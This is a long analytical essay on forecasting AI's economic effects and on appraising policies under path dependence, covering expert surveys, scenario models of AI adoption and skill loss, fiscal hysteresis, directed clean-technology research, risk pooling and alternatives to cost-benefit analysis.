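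How much such models help across a break is an empirical question that old data can't answer well. Text from 2025 includes accounts of the 2008 crisis, so a language model trained on it may "forecast" 2009 well just by repeating them. Landgrebe and Smith raise the same concern about tests whose answers have leaked into training data, and they concede that tasks created after a model's training ends are a partial remedy. For economic forecasts, this means recording the predictions before the outcomes exist and comparing them with simple forecasts, such as the latest figure or a five-year average, over a period that includes a break.

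## Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with very good track records and 401 members of the public how they expected AI to affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports their forecasts, early enough for others to check them.

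### The overall forecast and the rapid scenario

Respondents first forecast the American economy without assuming any scenario, then forecast it under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent.

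The table shows median forecasts in percent. Each cell gives the overall forecast before the slash and the forecast under rapid progress after it. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Skilled forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, 2025–29 | 2.5 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.5 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
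| Output growth, 2045–49 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.8 / 4.5 |
| Total factor productivity growth to 2030 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity growth to 2050 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| Participation in 2030 | 61.0 / 59.1 | 61.1 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 60.6 |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3 / 55.0 | 60.0 / 54.0 | 58.2 / 54.6 | 60.0 / 57.7 |

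Economists thought that moderate or rapid progress in AI was more likely than not, but their overall growth forecast was barely above the recent rate of 2.4 percent. In their written explanations, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power to hold growth back. They forecast a larger change in labour force participation, from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, while the CBO projects about 62 percent.

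Economists' forecasts span wide ranges under rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their typical 80 percent ranges for 2050 in this scenario as 1 to 7 percent for economic growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation. These are medians of individual ranges, so they leave out much of the disagreement between economists. For growth to 2030 under rapid progress, the typical range is 1.2 to 5.5 percent, but it widens to 1.2 to 6.4 percent when Karger and colleagues pool everyone's probabilities. The researchers did not ask for productivity ranges.

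Readers can learn little about the rapid scenario from the overall forecast. If we treat the medians as means, a 14 percent chance of 3.5 percent growth and an overall forecast of 2.5 percent imply average growth of about 2.3 percent across the other two scenarios. The possibility of rapid progress therefore raises the overall forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points.

An average forecast may match none of the scenarios behind it. Suppose unemployment will be 4 percent if progress is slow, 5 percent if it is moderate and 12 percent if it is rapid. With the economists' probabilities, the mean is 5.6 percent. This is the right number for estimating the expected cost of unemployment benefits, provided that each unemployed person costs the same, but not for deciding how many claimants job centres should be able to handle. Centres with room for 7 percent of the labour force would have no queue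 at the average, but there is a 14 percent chance that they would be short of places for another 5 percent. Pooling the risk across regions would not help much, because rapid progress would reach all of them at about the same time.

Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The survey's probabilities may also be out of date. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these tests, the length of software task that the best models could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is already close to the software part of the survey's slow scenario for 2030, although the survey also required AI to be as cheap and reliable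 as people.

### What the scenario exercises hold fixed

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, used a model to work out what different assumptions about AI imply. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research body at the AI developer Anthropic. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity by

$$\Delta\ln\text{TFP}\approx 0.6\,m\,d\,a$$

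where 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of work that AI can affect, $d$ is the fraction of that work on which people actually use it, and $a$ is the gain in logarithms each time they do. In the "substantial" scenario for 2030, $m$ is 0.30, $d$ is 0.40 and $a$ is 0.45, so productivity rises by about 3 percent. Output rises by more, because firms also add capital.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
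|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(Cognitive jobs are management, professional, sales and office jobs.)

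From the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, output grows by an average of about 3.6 percent a year in the substantial scenario and 7.6 percent in the extreme one. The economists' forecast of 3.3 percent under rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario, where AI performs only 12 percent of the work. This fits another finding by Karger and colleagues, that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expect such AI to arrive at different times.

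Forecasts may also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable and widely used AI would be, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. Members of the public who forecast growth directly in the earlier survey expected 2.4 percent a year over five years.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Their model fixes the normal unemployment rate at 3.8 percent, regardless of AI's effects. Displaced workers who move to another occupation immediately earn its full wage, although studies of past job losses found that earnings stayed low for years. The model has no financial crises, and layoffs do not reduce demand. A temporary burst of job losses therefore can't permanently raise unemployment or lower wages in the model, so its results are not evidence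 against lasting damage from AI. The longest-lasting effect in the model comes through research, which grows with output. If AI's boost to research ended, the extra stock of ideas would take about 14 years to halve.

The Government Office for Science wrote five narrative scenarios for 2030 instead of using equations. Each combines different outcomes for six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how many workers it displaces. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. They have no probabilities attached, and the future may combine several of them or move from one to another.

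Temporary disruptions can have lasting effects in these stories. In "Slow Burn", a fall in AI share prices in 2028 slows British growth for a while. The market has mostly recovered by 2030, but developers have turned towards industrial production and cheaper applications, which favours China. In "Augmented Growth", the economy booms while many workers lose cognitive skills and struggle whenever AI systems fail. These effects are plausible, but they come from the writers' judgement. The stories don't specify how large or long a disruption would have to be to prevent the economy from recovering.

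### Two stable levels of AI use

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) built a model that does have such thresholds. People choose between working unaided and working with AI. The payoff from unaided work is the person's own skill, $s$, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. In their main example, the payoff from working with AI is $b-0.25x$, where $b$ is the basic benefit of AI and $x$ is the share of people using it. This payoff falls as $x$ rises because AI-assisted work is less original, and so less valuable, when many others produce something similar. People tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch at random.

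Once skills have adjusted, their average is $1-x$. For someone with average skill, the advantage of using AI is

$$(b-0.25x)-(1-x)=b-1+0.75x$$

If $b=0.6$, using AI is worse than working unaided by 0.4 when nobody else uses it and better by 0.35 when everyone does. Using AI becomes the better choice once about 53 percent of people use it, so both low and high use are stable. When nearly everyone uses AI, people earn about 0.35, compared with 1 if everyone worked unaided. But nobody gains by giving up AI while others keep using it, because they would start with almost no skill.

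With a little random switching, AI use stays low until $b$ reaches about 0.925 and then jumps. It stays high until $b$ falls to about 0.325. If $b$ rises from 0.6 to 0.97 for long enough to change people's habits and then returns to 0.6, AI use remains high.

This calculation gives everyone the average skill. But people who still work unaided keep practising, so they are more skilled than average and have less reason to switch. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill, the threshold for rising use moved to about 0.96 and the threshold for falling use to about 0.79. The same temporary rise in $b$ to 0.97 then has no permanent effect, because AI use falls back when $b$ returns to 0.6. Using the average had greatly overstated lock-in.

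The size of the correction depends on how long people stick to one way of working compared with how quickly unused skills fade. If an unused skill halves in two months, the two stable states disappear once people's choices typically persist for about eight months. But such persistence also divides the population into skilled people and people who depend on AI, so an average skill of 0.6 could describe a population of similar people or one split between these two groups.

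AI's abilities stay fixed in this model. If AI keeps improving, $b$ will pass the upper threshold and stay above it, and high use will be the only stable state. The lower threshold would matter only if AI later became more expensive, less useful or unavailable.

### When stopping AI use is not enough

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, modelled the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, $z$, which runs from 0 to 1. People maintain it by exploring: diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. In the numerical example, it changes at the rate

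$$\frac{dz}{dt}=4s\,z^2(1-z)-(1-s)z,\qquad s=0.85-0.6a$$

where $s$ is the amount of exploring and $a$ is AI use, from 0 to 1. Exploring builds more ability when people already have some, because they have better routines and mentors. Without exploring, the ability decays.

When nobody uses AI, $z$ settles at about 0.95 if it starts above 0.046. If AI use stays above about 0.58, $z$ falls towards zero. If people then stop using AI altogether, $z$ recovers from 0.06 but keeps falling from 0.04, in which case only retraining or some other change in how people learn can raise it again.

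With these numbers, the loss becomes irreversible only after about 95 percent of the ability is gone. Battu did not estimate the numbers from data, so they cannot be used to judge how close any real workforce is to the threshold. The result also depends on the $z^2$ term, which makes lost ability especially hard to rebuild. If the exponent were below 1, recovery would be smooth. If AI encouraged people to explore more, for example by suggesting competing explanations to test, using it would raise their ability.

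The two models therefore predict different outcomes if AI became unavailable. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, people would practise again and their skills would return. In Battu's model, a workforce below the threshold would not recover.

### What researchers have measured

Neither model's thresholds come from data. The evidence Frigerio and colleagues cite concerns the assumption that relying on AI weakens skills. In randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, people did better at mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension with AI assistance, but could do worse afterwards without it. In other experiments, people learned more when AI gave explanations and left the decision to them than when it recommended an answer. These studies support a short-term loss of skill under some kinds of assistance, but do not show that the loss lasts or that there are two stable states.

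Battu proposes a more direct test. Researchers would randomly assign people to different histories of AI use that end at the same level of use, then give them unfamiliar problems to solve unaided. If performance still depended on these histories and targeted retraining closed the gap between groups, that would support the model. The experiment would have to run long enough to distinguish a permanent loss from a slow recovery. Economists face the same difficulty when they study unemployment after recessions.

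Employment data are also inconclusive. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar falls in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Even if AI caused the falls, it is too early to know whether these workers will catch up.

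### The record of past technologies

The case for expecting a good average outcome from AI is strong. Past technologies automated much work, yet labour force participation stayed fairly stable, and changes in the population explain most of its movements. Machines that take over some tasks often make the remaining ones more valuable. In standard growth models, firms eventually build enough new capital for the gains to reach workers as higher wages. On this view, economists were right to start from past growth rates, and models of permanent harm depend on special assumptions about how people lose and regain skills.

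Applying this record to AI means assuming that new work for people will keep appearing. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The historical average had therefore shifted before generative AI arrived. The modest scenario continues the more recent rate, while the extreme scenario has no new tasks. Electricity and computers left people plenty of work that machines could not do, so the average of past cases would be a poor guide to an AI that could also learn most new tasks as they appeared.

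The optimistic case also depends on the supply of capital expanding easily. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI if a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If the supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI.

Even if both assumptions hold, the average outcome can be good while some people suffer large losses. In the main version of the extreme scenario, output is almost a third higher and the average wage rises, in line with the historical record, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher.

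## Judging policies when the path matters

Governments have to choose policies before they know which AI scenario, or which kind of recession, they will face. The standard method is cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each possible result of a policy, weights each value by the result's probability and adds them up. Defenders of this method have a good answer to the objection that it misleads because averages can mislead about an economy with only one history.

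### Averaging over whole histories

Cost-benefit analysis can treat a policy as a set of possible histories rather than one fixed plan. The analyst lists these histories, including later decisions and how early choices affect them, and then averages over the whole list. The method fails only if the list leaves out histories that matter or if nobody knows the probabilities.

Suppose a city can build a tram line now or start with a bus lane. Demand on the route will turn out high or low with equal chances, and the city will know which after five years. The net benefits, in millions of pounds, are:

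| Plan | High demand | Low demand | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tram now | 200 | −80 | 60 |
| Build the bus lane and keep it | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Build the bus lane, then the tram if demand is high | 150 | 30 | 90 |

An analyst who compares the tram and the bus lane as fixed plans recommends the tram, because its mean is 60 million and the bus lane's is 40 million. But starting with the bus lane lets the city wait for information, which raises the bus lane's mean to 90 million even after the costs of delay and conversion. The extra 50 million is the bus lane's option value. The firms in Dixit's model delay entering a market for the same reason. The first appraisal was wrong because it left out a possible history, and averaging over all the possible histories corrects it.

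Starting with the bus lane is better unless the chance of high demand is above about 69 percent, so officials who disagree about whether it is 30 or 60 percent can still agree to start there.

Path dependence can favour early commitment as well as delay, because committing early can change the odds. If the tram attracted homes and offices and raised the chance of high demand from 50 to 70 percent, building it now would have a mean of 116 million, compared with 90 million for waiting.

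The option to repeal a policy is also worth less if repeal would not undo the policy's effects. Palley (2023), in *Broadening the application of hysteresis in economics*, argues that American trade policy helped to shrink trade unions by speeding up the decline of manufacturing. He expects that bringing factories back would not revive the unions, because they grew out of the politics of the 1930s and early 1940s. He does not test this argument, but anyone who judged the original policy reversible because tariffs can be restored would have missed the possibility that its effect on unions would last.

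### Fiscal support that pays for itself

In a deep recession, the possibility most often left out of a policy appraisal is that the recession will do lasting harm. DeLong and Summers (2012), in *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy*, worked out when government spending that prevents such harm would pay for itself. They considered an economy with high unemployment and interest rates already near zero, where the central bank cannot or will not do more.

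In their example, an extra dollar of spending raises output by 1.50 dollars. About a third of that returns as tax, so government debt rises by 50 cents. At a real interest rate of 1 percent, the interest on that debt is half a cent a year. Suppose also that each dollar of output lost in the recession lowers future output by one cent a year. The spending then preserves 1.5 cents of output a year, which brings in half a cent of tax, just enough to pay the interest.

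More generally, the spending pays for itself if

$$(r-g)(1-m\tau)\le h\,m\,\tau$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate on government debt, $g$ is the economy's growth rate, $m$ is the multiplier (the rise in output per dollar spent), $\tau$ is the tax rate and $h$ is the share of each dollar of lost output that carries over to every future year. The left side is the yearly cost of stopping the new debt from growing relative to output, and the right side is the extra yearly tax. With growth of 2.5 percent, DeLong and Summers calculated the highest interest rate at which the condition holds:

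| Lasting harm, $h$ | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| 0.025 | 2.99% | 3.73% | 4.95% |
| 0.05 | 3.49% | 4.96% | 7.40% |
| 0.10 | 4.48% | 7.43% | 12.30% |

In the first row, the interest rate is below the growth rate, so debt shrinks relative to output even without hysteresis. Lasting harm matters only at higher interest rates. If growth were 1.8 percent a year, as the CBO now projects, every figure in the table would be 0.7 points lower.

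In a comment published with the paper, the economist Valerie Ramey objected that most of the proposed mechanisms produce harm that fades. With a multiplier of 1.5, an $h$ of 0.025 and an interest rate of 4 percent, the extra tax is worth about 1.6 times the new debt if the harm is permanent. If the harm fades by 3 percent a year, the tax covers just over half the debt, and at 10 percent it covers about a fifth. To cover all of it, the harm must fade by less than about 1 percent a year. Unit-root tests would need centuries of data to distinguish such slow fading from permanent harm.

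DeLong and Summers knew that the effects might last one generation rather than three, and they meant $h$ to be a permanent equivalent of the true effect. Rowthorn's comment, also titled *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy*, extends the condition to harm that stays constant or decays. Spending can also be worthwhile without paying for itself. In the example, even if the harm fades by 10 percent a year, each dollar spent raises output by 1.50 dollars at once and prevents later output losses worth about 33 cents.

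Ramey also doubted that government spending could prevent the harm at all. In American data from 1939 to 2008, output peaked about six quarters after an unexpected rise in government spending and was back to normal after sixteen, while business investment fell. Ramey estimated the multiplier at about 0.5. Jordà and colleagues similarly found that cuts in interest rates had no clear long-run effect on output.

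However, most of Ramey's data come from periods when the economy was not deeply depressed, and DeLong and Summers agree that such spending has little benefit in normal times. Ramey looked for a larger multiplier between 1933 and 1951, when interest rates were very low and unemployment was often high, and found none. But the estimate for months of high unemployment was too imprecise to rule out a multiplier of 1.5. The case for self-financing support is therefore respectable when interest rates are at zero and government borrowing is cheap, but weak otherwise.

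### Steering research

Governments can also try to change the path of technology. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs and in which researchers work on whichever pays better. Two forces steer them, as *Endogenous green technology innovation and diffusion with strategic international spillovers* explains. Inputs that are scarce and expensive reward improvement, which favours the weaker technology, while a large market rewards it too, which favours the stronger one. In simplified form, the return to clean research relative to dirty research is proportional to

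$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_d$ are the productivities of the two technologies, $\alpha$ is the share of machines in production, and $\varepsilon$ measures how easily users can substitute one input for the other. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the size of the market matters more and research goes to the more advanced technology.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one third, $\varepsilon$ is 3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one. Clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so nobody does it without a policy. A subsidy that multiplies its return by 2.5 moves researchers to the clean technology. If they improve it by 5 percent a year while the dirty one stands still, it catches up after about 14 years, and the subsidy can stop soon afterwards. If the government waits ten years while the dirty technology improves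 at the same rate, catching up takes 24 years, and the subsidy must initially multiply the return by almost five.

This is why Acemoglu and colleagues found that temporary policies can be enough when the inputs are close substitutes, and that delay is costly. They also recommend combining a carbon tax with a research subsidy, because a tax that had to both cut pollution now and redirect research would be higher than the pollution alone justified.

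Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, looked for these effects in the patents of 3,412 firms and individuals between 1986 and 2005. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Because firms sell in different countries, changes in fuel taxes affected some more than others. A 10 percent increase in fuel prices led to about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

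Past research also influenced what firms invented. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of past dirty patents filed 5.6 percent more dirty patents but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. Firms also filed more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing clean research. In a simulation with fuel prices at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices brought this forward to 2020. When Aghion and colleagues removed the influence of past patents, the same price rise had much less effect, so path dependence slows the shift to clean technology at first and then speeds it up.

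However, their estimates imply a weaker effect than permanent lock-in. When a firm's own history and its neighbours' influence are combined, a 10 percent larger ratio of dirty to clean knowledge raises the ratio of new dirty to new clean patents by only about 7 percent. An early lead therefore shrinks slowly, whereas in Arthur's model of competing technologies it grows. A temporary policy would speed up a change that might otherwise take decades, which can still matter a great deal when pollution accumulates in the meantime.

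Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, repeated the analysis with patents from 2000 to 2016 and added emission standards for new cars. They confirmed that past clean research leads to more clean research. A 10 percent higher fuel tax raised clean patenting by almost 3 percent. Tax made up only about a third of the fuel price in their data, so the effect of a given percentage rise in price is close to the earlier estimate. Stricter standards also increased clean patenting, mainly for electric and hydrogen vehicles, but they found no evidence that taxes or standards reduced dirty patenting. Gessner, in *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, found that stricter European standards also led to more low-emission research among carmakers' suppliers.

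Ignoring this kind of learning in an appraisal can lead officials to reject a policy that later looks cheap. *Risk-opportunity analysis for transformative policy design and appraisal* (Mercure, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Britain's first subsidies for offshore wind, which cost about £280 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. When the paper was written, officials valued a tonne saved in the power sector at £14. On emissions alone, the subsidies cost twenty times what they were worth, so the case for them depended on later wind farms being cheaper. But this example is a success chosen in hindsight, and the same argument would have supported technologies whose costs never fell. A fair appraisal has to include those cases too.

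### Sharing risk

In risk sharing, adding up expected money can miss the benefit altogether. Suppose two people play the 1.5-or-0.6 coin gamble with separate coins and split their combined money equally after every round. Each person's wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 a quarter of the time, by 1.05 half the time and by 0.6 a quarter of the time. The compound factor is

$$1.5^{1/4}\times1.05^{1/2}\times0.6^{1/4}\approx0.998$$

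Alone, each player's typical wealth falls by about 5 percent a round. When two players pool their wealth, it falls by only 0.2 percent, and when three do, it grows by 1.6 percent. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round in every case, so an appraisal based on expected money would show no gain from pooling, while one based on logarithmic utility would show a gain equal to the rise in compound growth.

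For $n$ people whose wealth follows geometric Brownian motion, with a correlation $\rho$ between any two people's luck, continual pooling gives each member a growth rate of

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With mean growth of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent, a person alone achieves long-run growth of 3 percent, and a member of a pool of ten achieves 4.8 percent if the members' shocks are independent. If the shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the pool of ten achieves only 3.9 percent, and no pool, however large, exceeds 4 percent. A national scheme can therefore protect people well against illness or the failure of one firm, but much less well against a recession that hits everyone.

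The formula leaves out some drawbacks of pooling. A member of a pool of ten keeps only a tenth of any gain from working harder or choosing investments carefully. If this weaker incentive reduced mean growth by more than 1.8 points, everyone in the independent pool would be worse off than alone. Lucky members also have a reason to leave. A player who tosses a head while the other tosses a tail gives up 0.45 units for every unit staked, so the players need to agree to share before they toss, or somebody has to make them share.

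### Applying results from elsewhere

Governments often rely on evaluations of programmes tried elsewhere. These evaluations usually report an average effect, but path dependence can make that average a poor guide to how well the programme will work in a new place.

In the earlier unemployment model with stable states at 5 and 20 percent, suppose an emergency hiring scheme immediately lowers unemployment by 2 points. An area at 9 percent would have recovered anyway, so the scheme has no long-run effect there. An area at 11 percent drops to 9 and ends at 5 percent instead of 20. An area at 13 percent drops to 11 and still ends at 20. If evaluators try the scheme in nine areas at 9 percent and one at 11 percent, the average long-run effect is a reduction of 1.5 points, which no area experiences. The effect would be about ten times as large in a country whose areas were mostly at 11 percent,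 and almost zero if they were mostly at 13 percent. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting each area's starting rate, though few trials are large enough to locate a threshold.

Research on car standards seems to have had a similar problem. Two earlier studies found no effect of the standards on green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh point out that for most of the years studied, the average firm already met the standards, so it had nothing to respond to. The earlier results were therefore little help in predicting the effect of the much stricter rules that the European Union and the United States introduced around 2010.

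Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may change under another, because people take policy into account when they make decisions. In the insider model of wages, for example, surprise boosts to demand have lasting effects, so an evaluator with data on past surprises would recommend boosting demand after every recession. But once workers expected the boosts, they would set higher wages in advance, and employment would stay where it was. Palley concludes that monetary policy cannot systematically reverse job losses in this model.

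The Lucas critique shows that an estimate made under one policy may not hold under another, but it doesn't show how much the estimate will change. Ramey used it to question the assumption that American borrowing would stay cheap, and pointed to Greece, where interest rates were similar to American ones until 2007 and later reached 25 percent. The comparison is weak because Greece had no currency of its own. The American government could also have protected itself against rising rates by borrowing for longer, since in June 2012 it could borrow for 30 years at 0.36 percent above inflation.

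### Alternatives to a single expected value

If the probabilities are unknown, listing more histories does not produce a reliable average. Mercure and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation when a policy is meant to transform an industry. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for policies that leave prices and economic relationships roughly unchanged, where it matters little who wins and loses and the expected values are reliable. For other policies they propose risk-opportunity analysis, which has five steps:

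1. Map the system and its feedbacks.
2. Estimate the median result of each policy for each thing that matters, such as jobs, health or emissions.
3. Use stress tests to look for the worst outcomes.
4. Identify the future options that each policy would create.
5. Report all of this to ministers without combining it into one number.

Mercure and colleagues prefer medians because a few extreme events can dominate a mean. For a power law with an exponent of 1.5, halving the typical error of an estimated mean takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. But a median can ignore extreme events altogether. Suppose a flood barrier costs £1 million a year and prevents a loss of £1 billion that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The median result is a net loss of £1 million a year, although the mean is a net gain of £9 million. The stress test would reveal the flood,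 but the method doesn't specify how much weight a minister should give it.

When ministers do the weighting, analysts no longer have to hide moral choices inside a price for a human life. But two ministers can then read the same report and defend opposite policies. The search for opportunities is especially easy to abuse, since almost any subsidy might create some future option.

In robust decision making, analysts run each policy through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them. One common measure is regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same conditions. In the city's case, the largest regret is 110 million for building the tram now and 50 million for starting with the bus lane, so starting with the bus lane is the more robust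 choice.

That conclusion can depend on a single assumption. Suppose the analysis also includes a case of extremely high demand, in which the immediate tram is worth 400 million and the bus lane followed by a tram is worth 250 million. The bus lane's largest regret is then 150 million, and the tram becomes the preferred choice, however unlikely the new case is. Choosing which cases to include is therefore partly a judgement about probability. Mercure and colleagues think the method suits company boards and military planners, but worry that the public would see it as a black box.

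Scenario tests use a handful of detailed stories instead. The British government's AI scenarios are meant for such tests. Officials can follow the stories easily and may notice problems that a model omits. However, without probabilities, officials cannot tell whether protection against a bad scenario is worthwhile.

| Method | What analysts must supply | Where judgement enters | How a poor policy could pass |
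|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value over histories | Histories, money values and probabilities | Pricing lives and nature; guessing the odds | Optimistic odds hidden in a precise total |
| Risk-opportunity analysis | Feedbacks, medians, worst cases and options | Weighing unlike results | A vague promise of future opportunities |
| Robust decision making | A model and a wide range of assumptions | Setting the range and the test of failure | A range that omits its bad cases |
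| Scenario tests | A few detailed stories | Choosing the stories | Stories that suit the policy |

*Which analytical tools are suited to transformative change?*, a New Zealand working paper, also finds that cost-benefit analysis has significant limitations for this kind of policy, but considers some of them at least partly fixable. One remedy is to calculate the break-even probability, as with the 69 percent for the tram, and ask whether the true probability is likely to be higher or lower. This requires much less knowledge than estimating a full set of probabilities, and a policy can still fail the test.

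Governments can test claims about future options in a similar way. Before building the bus lane, the city could write down how many passengers would justify a tram, what the conversion would cost and when it would decide. A ministry that subsidises a new technology could publish how far it expects costs to fall as use grows, and when it would stop paying. Mercure and colleagues warn that a government that withdraws support just before a technology becomes commercial may waste everything it has spent. The stopping rule should therefore depend on whether costs are falling as fast as predicted, since a promising technology may still be far from competitive at the first review.
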